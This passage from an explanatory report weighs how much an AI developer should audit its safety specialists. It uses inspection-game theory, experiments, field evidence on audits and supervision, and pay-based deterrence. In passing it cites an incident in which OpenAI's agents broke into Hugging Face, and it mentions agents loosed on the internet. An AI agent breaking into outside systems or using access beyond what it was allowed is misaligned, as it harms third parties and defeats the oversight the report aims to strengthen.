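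*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this argument famous. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain, because the police respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In this kind of game, changing one player's payoffs changes only what the opponent does.

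The paradox holds only when the stake is big enough to deter someone in the first place, which in the invented case means more than $200,000. Below that, the specialist waives the test every time, however often the auditor checks. Raising her stake from $150,000 to $250,000 would therefore cut unsafe decisions from 100% to 20%, but raising it further would not reduce them any more.

It also disappears if the company can commit. Suppose a computer selects decisions for audit at random, at a published rate just above 40%, and managers cannot change the audit budget. Then the specialist never waives a test, and if her stake doubles, the company can cut the rate to just above 20% without increasing unsafe decisions. Das and colleagues prove a similar result for the agency in their model, which also commits in advance: higher penalties or cheaper audits never make it worse off. So higher pay and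 other ways of raising the stake can safely replace some audits, but only if staff believe that the remaining audits will take place.

Critics have doubted whether a single encounter between two people is the right model. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), an exchange with Tsebelis, William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated. This seems right for a company, where auditors and specialists meet repeatedly. An auditor who expects to be there next year has a reason to maintain a reputation for checking, even when this month's audits find nothing, and this partly commits her to keep checking.

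Ishikawa and Fontanari drop the assumption that people calculate so carefully. In their simulations, a limited number of citizens and inspectors copy whichever of their peers are doing better, until everyone in each group behaves alike. Very high penalties tend to eliminate crime, but so do penalties barely larger than the gain from it. Crime is most likely to take over at penalties in between. More worryingly, when inspectors are very scarce and crime starts out rare, inspectors who look for crime do worse than those who don't, so they all stop looking and crime takes over. A developer with a handful of auditors and mostly conscientious staff somewhat resembles this case. But nobody in these simulations ever tries something that no peer is doing, so inspection can't return once it has died out, whereas a real board could restart it after the first scandal.

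### Laboratory tests of the paradox

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Some could then steal from one another, while others could pay to inspect a possible thief and earn a reward for catching one. Each theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. The punishment was 6 points in half the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other half, with the order reversed for half the sessions.

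The theory predicts that players would inspect 83% of the time under the low punishment and 20% under the high one, and steal half the time under both. Inspection did fall when punishment rose, but by less than predicted, and theft fell as well. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not perfect strategists. Inspectors kept inspecting when a perfect strategist would have stopped, and thieves responded to their own penalty.

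A newer experiment found that heavier penalties can go with more checking. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One player could take money meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the probability that a theft would be detected, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The penalty was set by the third player, by the enforcer or at random by a computer. Enforcers chose higher detection rates alongside higher penalties when a person had set the penalty, but not when the computer had.

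Potential takers saw the penalty but not the detection rate, and on average they expected about the same chance of detection at every penalty level. They still took less often when the penalty was higher. There is little evidence about the highest penalty, because only four groups had a player who chose it.

The two experiments found different effects of a bigger penalty on checking, but in both it reduced violations, which counts against the strict version of the paradox. However, the participants were playing short anonymous games for a few euros, while an audit manager has a budget to defend and much more time to notice that her audits find nothing. Friehe and colleagues' other result may be more useful to an AI developer. If people don't infer the level of checking from the size of the penalty, a company that audits heavily should tell its staff that it does.

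### Models of auditing AI developers

Several recent papers apply this kind of theory to AI, but almost none is about employees. The closest to the subject is *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), which models a government, private auditors and AI companies. Auditors choose whether to invest in good tools. Auditors with good tools catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, and auditors without them never do. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how safe to be, and unsafe development is faster.

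The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones, so it has to pay them based on results. In the model, paying a bounty for every unsafe company caught fails completely. Companies act safely when they face a good auditor, so she finds nothing, earns no bounty and can't recover the cost of her tools. She then stops investing in them, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those later found to have missed unsafe behaviour. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of auditing well. This works much better in their simulations, but auditors still become complacent during quiet periods. It is also less effective with about ten AI companies than with 50, and there are fewer than ten frontier developers. The government also has to find out about incidents the auditors missed.

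In the inspection game, by contrast, a larger reward for catching the specialist makes the specialist behave better. The results differ because the specialist can't see how carefully the auditor is working, while the companies in Bova et al. can. Staff at a small AI developer would probably know which auditors understand reinforcement learning and which only read the forms. A bonus per finding might therefore give the company auditors who are good at catching people only until staff notice how good they are.

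A board that judges its auditors by the number of faults they report can't tell from that number alone whether few reports mean careful auditing and good behaviour or hardly any auditing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, shows that when an authority sees only the number of offenders caught, raising the expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it reduces how much monitoring the authority can get its agent to do.

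*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) is also about a firm, in this case an operator that must remove people's data from a trained model. An auditor decides how intensively to check. More intensive checks are more likely to reveal inadequate removal, but they cost more. The paper assumes the auditor knows the model's technical characteristics and how much data must be removed, which is more than an auditor of staff judgements could usually know.

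*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI model as the potential offender. One model writes code, a second decides whether to challenge it, and a third component keeps adjusting the rewards of both. Confidently wrong answers fell by as much as 52% on programming tests. The adjustment has to be continual because no fixed set of rewards keeps the two models at the intended outcome of honest answers with little auditing. The same problem applies to staff, but the method doesn't, because a company can't continually rewrite its employment contracts.

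An AI company also differs from an employee in ways that affect how much auditing is needed to deter it. It can't resign and join a rival, and it has no career outside its own business. Fines can also take much more from it than from any employee. Conclusions about how auditors behave therefore probably apply to an internal audit team better than conclusions about audited companies apply to employees.

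### What changes for specialists

Low detection rates are the biggest problem for the basic calculation. In the invented case, *d* must be at least 20% for any audit rate to work, because the $100,000 gain is 20% of the $500,000 stake. An auditor who catches only 10% of faults could examine every decision and still deter nobody. A company in that position should spend money on better auditors before more audits.

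Auditors also have some chance, *f*, of faulting a sound decision, which is a real danger in a field where competent people disagree. A specialist who behaves well now also risks her stake, so only the difference between *d* and *f* deters her, and the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *f*) × *L* ≥ *g*. If *f* is 10%, the company has to audit 50% of decisions instead of 40%. A careful specialist then runs a 5% risk of losing $500,000 on each decision, an expected cost of $25,000. She may well ask for higher pay to compensate, or move to a job without audits. If auditors fault good decisions as often as bad ones, auditing has no deterrent effect.

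The risk of a wrongful finding can also make auditors timid. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, an auditor is penalized for challenging a sound answer. Suppose the human auditor faces such a penalty, a loss of standing worth an invented $50,000, and detects every fault, as in their basic model. The share of unsafe decisions then rises from 10% to 40%, because she won't risk a challenge until unsafe decisions are common.

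Risk aversion lowers the audit rate the company needs. Most people dislike a small chance of losing half of what they own more than they dislike losing the average amount for certain. Suppose the specialist has $1 million in all, including the $500,000 at stake, and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, a textbook assumption. An audit rate of 31% would then deter her, instead of 40%. But a colleague with $10 million, as an early employee of a successful AI company might have, needs a rate of 39%, because losing $500,000 would affect him much less.

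The deterrence condition does not include the harm from an unsafe decision. That omission is fine for a $100,000 theft but less so for a decision that could cause $1 billion of damage, because no employee has close to that much to lose. Suppose that one unsafe decision in a thousand causes such a disaster, so that the average unsafe decision does $1 million of harm. An audit that costs $10,000 and catches half of unsafe decisions early enough to reverse them is then worth its price if just 2% of decisions are unsafe, for whatever reason. The company might reasonably audit every decision, well above the 40% that deterrence requires. It will be less willing to do so if most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

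Conscience lowers the audit rate a company needs. Friehe and colleagues include it in their model as a moral cost that a person subtracts from the gain. If waiving a test would trouble the specialist as much as losing $60,000, her net gain is $40,000, and an audit rate of 16% is enough to deter her.

Conscience can also lead a specialist to waive the test. She may feel no guilt if she thinks the test is worthless or that delaying the release would cause deaths. She may also expect a competent auditor to agree with her, and deterrence depends on the detection rate she expects, not the true one. If she sees only a 10% chance that an audit would go against her, her expected loss is $50,000 even when she is certain of an audit, which is less than the $100,000 bonus. The company can change that expectation by explicitly requiring the test. Even if she thinks the rule is silly, auditing 25% of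 decisions is enough again if she sees an 80% chance that an auditor would notice she had broken it.

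## What happened where audits became more or less frequent?

Companies tend to audit most where they already suspect trouble, so heavily audited teams can look worse than lightly audited ones even when the audits work. The most informative studies therefore come from places where a lottery, or an event unrelated to anyone's conduct, changed the amount of auditing. All are from outside AI, and most concern theft, reckless lending or physical safety.

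### Roads in Java

In 2003, each of 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java was about to surface a road with a government grant, typically around $8,800. Government auditors normally audited about 4% of such projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes what happened when randomly chosen villages learned, before building started, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

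To find out how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug ten small holes in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They used local prices and wages to work out the road's likely cost, then compared it with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure normal losses.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the road's main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, though one of his statistical methods gave a drop of only 4.8 points for the roads alone, which could be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, when the engineers had already taken their measurements. So the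 threat of an audit seems to have reduced theft, rather than anything the auditors did once they arrived.

But nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when the audit rate, *p*, was 100%. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of these villages, mostly bad paperwork. Half had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In terms of the deterrence condition, *p* was at its maximum, but the detection rate multiplied by the stake was still too small to deter many officials. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and where they were certain to be audited, only about 6% of spending was missing. Olken did not assign the election dates, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the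 main one.

An auditor at an AI developer might have the same difficulty. She could easily see that someone had closed an alert without giving a reason, but it would be much harder to show that he had been careless.

Olken also tested whether monitoring by villagers would reduce missing spending. His team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in some villages attached an anonymous comment form. The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, apparently because labourers came to defend their own pay, but nobody had the same personal interest in missing gravel. Colleagues at an AI company may likewise be a poor substitute for auditors when the harm from an unsafe decision would fall on outsiders.

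### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Brazil's federal government has long used a lottery to decide which municipalities to audit. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) studies an experiment that temporarily raised the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points in some municipalities. The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with signs of corruption fell by about 15.

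The same threat had no detectable effect on patients' ratings of basic health care or on whether officials gave cash benefits only to eligible families. It may have affected procurement because procurement has formal rules and leaves records of bids and invoices. If so, audits at an AI developer should do more to get staff to run required tests than to make them interpret the results thoughtfully.

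Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that corruption was 8% lower in Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before, and that legal action against those involved was 20% more likely. The study covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

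A past audit reduced corruption by 8%, even though every municipality faces the same lottery next time. Using a model of politicians' choices, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a change in beliefs. After an audit, politicians think corruption is more likely to have consequences other than losing an election, such as legal trouble. Employees of an AI company may be similarly unsure what happens to people whom auditors catch, particularly if they have never heard of a case. The reduction is modest, though, and a company that audited a team once and then left it alone shouldn't expect a much larger one.

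### Random safety inspections

Workplace inspections deal with mostly unintended harm. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fall by 26%. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses.

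These inspections could have worked by making owners fear a fine or by pointing out hazards they hadn't noticed. The study can't fully separate the two effects, but for an AI developer, pointing out hazards would matter as much as the fear of a fine, because much of the evidence on the Hugging Face break-in suggests honest error.

A 2023 study by the same three researchers examined random inspections by the federal regulator. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of around 9%. The researchers estimated that the regulator could have prevented roughly twice as many by inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries. This counts somewhat against purely random auditing. Random selection makes audits hard to predict, but an auditor who also wants to fix mistakes should check more often where mistakes would do the most damage.

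### The bank supervisors who wouldn't move to Dallas

An American banking case from the 1980s is closer to the situation of frontier developers, because it involved supervisors with scarce skills and harm that took years to appear. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in deposits and lent them mainly to home buyers. In September 1983, the regional body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Texan politicians had wanted the move for decades, and Dallas had a better airport.

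Thirty-seven of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, and nearly all of those who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 thrifts between them by drawing a line across the map. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere that had to obey the same rules. Examiners, who worked in separate teams from the supervisors, still checked the district's thrifts, but examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many shrank from several days to part of one. The examiners mostly looked for technical breaches. The district lost nearly all of the expert judgement of its supervisors, who assessed whether loans were sound and managers competent,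 and pressed boards to fix problems.

The thrifts moved into commercial property and construction loans, which recent laws had opened to them and few of their managers understood. Over the following two years, the share of assets in these riskier investments averaged 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher than it would have been with normal supervision. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points. Thrifts' own capital had by then fallen to an average of about 3.5% of assets, so even modest losses on the new loans could have made many thrifts insolvent.

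These thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratio improved slightly, which made them look safer, but only because they made more use of accounting devices that inflated it. Without those devices, capital fell by about 1% of assets.

In early 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 level, and staff eventually sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing as soon as the visiting staff arrived, even though they knew nothing about these thrifts beforehand.

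Kandrac and Schlusche present evidence against other explanations, the most obvious being oil, which mattered a great deal to Texas and Louisiana. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took more risk than thrifts across the border in Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the same district had a different supervisor and showed no such change. Removing Texas from the data made almost no difference.

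In a rough calculation they call naive, Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the episode caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. Thrifts that failed in this district were also about three times as likely as others to have been short of the required capital a year earlier, so weak supervision both added to problems and delayed their discovery. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same conclusions.

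Before the move, the head of the regional body had warned that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market", which is at least as true of the skills needed to audit reinforcement learning. An AI developer could lose its few competent auditors to a rival and still complete the audit forms. If it behaved like the thrifts, its figures might look fine for a couple of years.

However, the owners of a thrift kept the profits from a risky loan while the insurance fund bore much of the loss, so they faced a stronger temptation than most employees do. Besides auditing, the supervisors visited regularly and could demand changes. The study therefore measures what happens when a whole system of oversight nearly collapses, and can't show what a company would lose by cutting its audit rate from 40% to 30%.

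There is also evidence, though less dramatic, that extra supervision helps even when the basic amount is adequate. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each region, which get more of their supervisors' attention, with similar banks that rank lower in their own regions. The closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier results, without lower growth or profits.

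### Nuclear inspectors and what they miss

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in two ways: specialists have to judge other specialists, and the worst accidents are very rare. Smaller faults are common. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. But a plant may have few recorded violations because it is well run or because its inspector misses many of them.

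Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 inspections to try to separate how often violations occurred from how often inspectors detected them. His models also allow for violations that last from one inspection to the next. He used the models to study how detection rates varied between inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

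Comparing inspectors' reports can reveal that violations went unrecorded. Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants, and one reports ten violations per visit while the other reports four. Unless the first is making them up, the second misses at least 60% of violations, and more if the first also misses some. An AI developer could estimate its own auditors' detection rates this way by rotating them between teams, although it would learn nothing about faults that all of them overlook.

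Feinstein's data came from the NRC's ordinary inspections, so they do not show the effect of adding more. They do bear on *d*, which the economic theory takes as given, and other evidence suggests that *d* can be low. In 1993 the anti-nuclear group Public Citizen compared the NRC's public reports with confidential reports by the industry's own inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings the industry had found, even though NRC inspectors had access to the industry's findings. Public Citizen was not neutral, and the NRC may have thought some of the faults too trivial to publish.

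The GAO later found that the NRC relied on its staff's professional judgement, and that its regional offices differed in how they identified and resolved problems. The GAO recommended that the NRC find out why, and the NRC agreed. More recently, refuelling errors led to a radiation incident in February 2021 at a government research reactor in Maryland. An inquiry by the NRC's inspector general found that NRC inspectors had not identified earlier fuel-handling incidents there that might have given people a chance to fix the problem (Thomas, 2023). It also found that the agency's procedures for such reactors were outdated and inadequate.

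Banks seem to know which of their inspectors are lenient. Kandrac and Schlusche cite evidence that some banks put off corrections until stricter supervisors arrive. One response is to check inspectors' work, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

The audit rate for nuclear plants may be low too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that NRC managers once estimated that inspectors see or otherwise evaluate 5% of a plant's activities each year. In the hypothetical case of the specialist who can gain $100,000 by waiving a test, an audit rate of 5% and a detection rate of 50% would deter her only if she stood to lose $4 million. The rate for dangerous activities must be higher than 5%, because inspectors concentrate on what matters and watch far more maintenance on emergency generators than changes of light bulbs.

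### Only some employees respond

The studies so far are mostly about organisations and their leaders. In 2002, Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor published the best-known experiment on ordinary employees, which took place at an American telephone fundraising company. Callers earned more when they recorded more pledges, which tempted them to make some up. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check, and the researchers varied how much of this checking the callers noticed.

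When checking seemed to become laxer, a significant fraction of callers cheated more, as the economic theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Whether callers cheated more was related to how they felt the company treated them in general.

If AI specialists vary in the same way, a company could cut its audits and see little change on average, because most of its staff would keep working carefully. The average is the right measure for false pledges, but one person who becomes less careful when checks are laxer may be enough to let an agent loose on the internet. Managers probably can't identify that person in advance, so they can't safely audit only the untrustworthy. Fair treatment may reduce the number of people who need watching, though, and it costs very little.

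### People change what they do to suit the audit

People who expect an audit may avoid the activity that auditors examine. A 2024 study by Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found this in Chile. The national comptroller used a scoring rule to choose which public bodies to audit, so the researchers could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. After an audit, public bodies bought less through competitive auctions and more through direct contracts with a chosen supplier. Auctions are meant to keep prices low and prevent favouritism, but they involve more steps for auditors to check, so officials who used them exposed themselves to more criticism.

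Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer. If auditors went through formal evaluations line by line but hardly looked at informal ones, staff would have a reason to do more of their testing informally. Auditors would then find fewer faults per evaluation, but the company would learn less about its models. To avoid this, auditors would have to ask which tests were missing as well as whether the recorded ones followed the rules.

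Officials in Brazil and Indonesia also adapted. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, finds that Brazilian mayors facing a higher audit risk asked for less infrastructure money. This may have prevented some waste, but it may also have left towns without roads they needed. In Javanese villages where an audit was certain, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than such relatives in other villages. That is a big increase, since only 30% of households had such work. The auditors did not look at family ties. Olken thinks that jobs for relatives probably replaced some of the stolen money, though he admits that officials may simply have wanted workers they trusted.

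Checking may also insult people who would have behaved well anyway. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this at the University of Zurich in an experiment published in 2006. One player had 120 points and could pass some to a second player, who received double the amount passed. Before the first player decided, the second player could set a minimum transfer.

When the minimum was 5 points, people who faced it gave 12.2 on average, while people whose partner chose not to impose it gave 25.1. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. Only the minimum of 20 increased giving, with averages of 25.4 and 17.4. The lowest minimum reduced giving the most because it annoyed people without forcing them to give much.

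Later repetitions of the experiment suggest that the effect is smaller. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the two milder versions, with 476 participants. They mostly found that some people gave less under control, but the reduction was usually too small to make control counterproductive.

A forced minimum is also quite different from an audit, where people are free to choose and their choices are checked afterwards. The experiment is more relevant to effort that developers rely on heavily but no rule requires, such as reading a strange transcript twice or telling the security team about a colleague's problem. Specialists might make less of this effort if managers presented audits as a way to find culprits, but neither experiment measured anything like that.

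### Do the effects level off?

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olken, Indonesian roads | Audit rate from 4% to 100% | Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% |
| Zamboni and Litschig, Brazilian municipalities | Yearly audit risk up about 20 points | Share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement down about 10 points; no detectable change in health care |
| Avis and colleagues, Brazilian municipalities | A past audit, compared with none | Later corruption 8% lower |
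| Levine, Toffel and Johnson, Californian workplaces | A random inspection, compared with none | Injuries down 9.4%; injury costs down 26% |
| Kandrac and Schlusche, American thrifts | Examinations down 28% and most supervisors gone for about two years | Riskier investments up 3.5 to 5 points of assets on average |
| Feinstein, American nuclear plants | Nothing; ordinary inspections | Models of missed violations; no estimate of the effect of more inspections |
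| Nagin and co-authors, call centres | Less visible checking | Some callers cheated more; many did not |
| Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, Chilean procurement | An audit, compared with none | Fewer auctions, more direct contracts |
| Falk and Kosfeld, laboratory | A forced minimum of 5 points | Average gift of 12.2 points, against 25.1 without it |

Each extra percentage point of audit risk was associated with a fall of about half a point in the corrupt share of procurement money in Brazil, but less than a tenth of a point in missing spending in Indonesia. This difference would fit with the first few audits having the largest effect. But the two studies measured different things in countries with different penalties, and most of the field studies compare only two levels of checking. Researchers would need to try several audit rates in the same place to show how the effect changes as audits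 become more frequent.

The deterrence condition also suggests that the effect of more frequent audits will level off, because once the audit rate is high enough to deter most people, raising it further changes few decisions. This is consistent with the results in Indonesia, where some money still went missing even when an audit was certain. The benefit of using audits to catch honest mistakes may not level off at the same point, since each additional decision examined is another chance to find one.

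### Rare catastrophes and expert judgement

All these studies count fairly common events. Even the thrift failures were common by the standards of AI catastrophes, as 26% of comparable thrifts outside the district failed. Testing directly whether more auditing prevents AI catastrophes is impossible in practice. Suppose more auditing halved a developer's yearly chance of causing one, from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data with extra auditing, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 900 years.

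Researchers could instead count earlier warning signs, such as waived tests or alerts that staff wrongly dismissed. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they record violations. This approach assumes that the decisions that lead to small failures also lead to large ones. That is plausible for the Hugging Face break-in but might be false for new kinds of accident.

The other big gap in the evidence is how audits affect expert judgement. The thrift supervisors exercised plenty of judgement, but Kandrac and Schlusche measured its effects by counting loans, and nobody graded the supervisors' individual decisions. The closest test of whether audit risk improves skilled work is probably Zamboni and Litschig's study of health care in Brazil, which found no improvement. That result does not count strongly against auditing specialists, however, because pat satisfaction is a crude measure of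 medical quality, and a test of auditing specialists would need to audit a doctor's employer very differently from a town's purchasing office.

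## Can higher pay and secure jobs replace some audits?

A company can audit less if its staff have more to lose, as long as they believe that the remaining audits will happen. For example, it can pay a specialist more than she could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost her money. Economists call this an efficiency wage, and *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) works out how large it has to be.

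### How much extra pay it takes

In their model, a worker either makes an effort or shirks, and her employer fires her if it catches her shirking. She makes the effort if

*w* ≥ *z* + *e* + *e* × (*a* + *b* + *r*) / *q*

Here *w* is her yearly pay, *z* is her yearly income when out of work, and *e* is the sum that would just compensate her for a year's effort. The employer catches shirkers at rate *q*, and the interest rate is *r*. People out of work find new jobs at rate *a*, so the average search lasts 1/*a* years. Jobs end for reasons other than shirking at rate *b*, so expected tenure is 1/*b* years.

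Pay must cover both what an employee would get without the job and the effort of doing it properly, plus a premium. The premium must be larger if the employer rarely catches shirkers, if new jobs are easy to find, or if she expects to leave soon.

The same condition gives the stake, *L*. The premium is her pay minus *z* and *e*, and *L* is the premium divided by (*a* + *b* + *r*). She works honestly if *q* × *L* is at least *e*. This has the same form as the deterrence condition, with the saved effort as the temptation.

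Suppose the specialist who can waive a test for a $100,000 bonus earns a premium of $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the interest rate is 5% and an audit detects the fault half the time.

| Average time to find an equally good job | Stake if she expects to stay 2 years | Stake if she expects to stay 10 years | Lowest audit rate that deters her (2 years; 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $15,900 | $16,500 | None is enough; none is enough |
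| One year | $129,000 | $174,000 | None is enough; none is enough |
| Four years | $250,000 | $500,000 | 80%; 40% |
| She never finds one | $364,000 | $1,333,000 | 55%; 15% |

A long expected tenure gives an employee much more to lose if she would struggle to find a similar job. If a rival would hire her within a month, eight extra years of expected tenure add only about $500 to what she stands to lose.

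A premium also stops discouraging shirking if every firm pays it, because a dismissed worker can earn the same premium elsewhere. Competing firms all have the same reason to pay it. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, high pay everywhere leads firms to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes workers fear dismissal again. Shapiro and Stiglitz think this matters most in lower-paid manual work. People who can run reinforcement learning currently face little threat of unemployment.

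Even where a premium deters, it can be an expensive substitute for audits because the company pays it to every employee every year, including the honest ones. Suppose ten specialists together make 100 decisions a year, each specialist has the $500,000 stake shown in the table, and an audit costs $10,000. Halving the audit rate from 40% to 20% saves $200,000 a year, but the company first has to double everyone's premium, which costs $2 million. The dropped audits would also have caught some honest mistakes, which higher pay mostly won't prevent.

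### A pension to lose

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes a cheaper way to deter police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. Each recruit pays an entrance fee, receives a small addition to salary each year, and collects a pension on retirement. An officer dismissed for misconduct loses the pension. The fee funds the salary additions and the pension, so honest officers earn no more overall than they would elsewhere, and the deterrent costs the employer almost nothing.

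If, as before, the company audits 40% of the specialist's decisions, notices half the faults and cancels the bonus of anyone it catches, she has a 20% chance of losing her pension and an 80% chance of keeping $100,000. A pension worth $400,000 is therefore enough. At an interest rate of 5%, her entrance fee would be $400,000 and her yearly addition $20,000. If the company audited only 10% of decisions, the pension would have to be worth $1.9 million.

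The pension also works as an incentive for people who are about to leave. Someone a month from retirement could still lose her whole pension, even though she has almost no future salary to lose. The same would be true of a specialist who has already accepted a rival's offer, if the company could withhold her pension after she left.

Few recruits could pay such a fee, and AI developers competing for staff often pay them signing bonuses. A company could instead start people on low pay and raise it later, but new recruits would have built up little deferred pay to lose. Akerlof and Katz show that in various simple cases, a firm does better to pay a premium than to tolerate shirking early in the contract.

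The company also gains by accusing an innocent employee, because it keeps her bond. Shapiro and Stiglitz consider this the more fundamental objection to such bonds, since outsiders can't easily check how hard someone worked. A firm that cheats may get a bad reputation, but job applicants often can't tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one. This problem would be particularly bad at an AI developer, where competent people disagree about whether a decision was unsafe. An independent panel would have to decide who forfeits the bond.

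For a pension to deter misconduct, employees must also expect to receive it if they behave. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply efficiency-wage theory to American police and note that state and city pension funds are badly underfunded. An officer who doubts the fund will pay has less reason to protect her pension, and a specialist might similarly doubt a promise from a young company that loses money.

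### Do employers trade pay against supervision?

If the theory is right, employers who supervise closely should be able to pay less. Groshen and Krueger (1989), in *The Structure of Supervision and Pay in Hospitals*, tested this with a 1985 government survey of about 300 American hospitals. A simple comparison can mislead, because a hospital where nurses are expensive may employ fewer of them per supervisor, so that close supervision coincides with high pay. Groshen and Krueger therefore used state and local rules that force some hospitals to employ more supervisors than they would choose. Georgia, for example, required one supervisory nurse for every 40 patients.

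The survey did not disclose which cities the hospitals were in, so the researchers could not look up the rules and instead used differences between ten unnamed urban areas as a stand-in, after adjusting for each area's general level of pay. Nurses earned less where there were more supervisors. On average, one supervisor oversaw 6.5 nurses, and the estimates imply that adding a second would be associated with 13.3% lower pay for nurses. That would save $10.53 an hour, but the extra supervisor would cost $15.39. These hospitals could apparently have saved money by employing fewer supervisors and paying nurses more.

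Groshen and Krueger found no such trade-off for radiographers, physical therapists or food service workers, but their method failed a statistical check for those jobs. The nursing result passed the check, but it comes from comparing ten places that may have differed in other ways.

*Is there a trade-off between supervision and wages?* (Rebitzer, 1995) found that contract maintenance workers under closer supervision earned less in the petrochemical industry, where careless maintenance can cause an explosion. But Jonathan Leonard's *Carrots and Sticks* (1987) found little evidence of a trade-off in 200 Californian high-technology firms, the closest of these employers to an AI developer. Leonard had nothing like the hospital rules to separate cause from effect, so his data could have hidden a real trade-off. Neal (1993) compared whole industries and found that high-wage industries supervised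 their workers at least as strictly as low-wage ones, contrary to what the theory predicts.

### Does higher pay reduce misconduct?

Two studies measured fairly directly whether better-paid people behave better, which a company needs to know if it wants to cut audits. In 1991 Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin compared plants belonging to one large American manufacturer. A company-wide union agreement kept pay much the same at every plant, but wages in the surrounding areas varied, so the premium over local wages differed between plants. Plants with a larger premium dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. So did plants in areas where other work was hard to find, as the theory predicts. However, dismissal figures include only workers whom managers caught and chose to fire.

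In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, Chen and Sandino (2012) studied employee theft at convenience stores. They compared each store's wages with those of similar workers at competing stores, and measured missing stock and cash. Stores that paid relatively well lost less, even after they accounted for differences in staff, monitoring and neighbourhood. Employees at these stores were also less likely to steal stock together. That could matter in a small safety team, where hiding a skipped test may require several people to keep quiet. The savings from reduced theft covered almost 40% of the cost of the higher pay, according to strategy+business' *Paying for Employee Honesty*.

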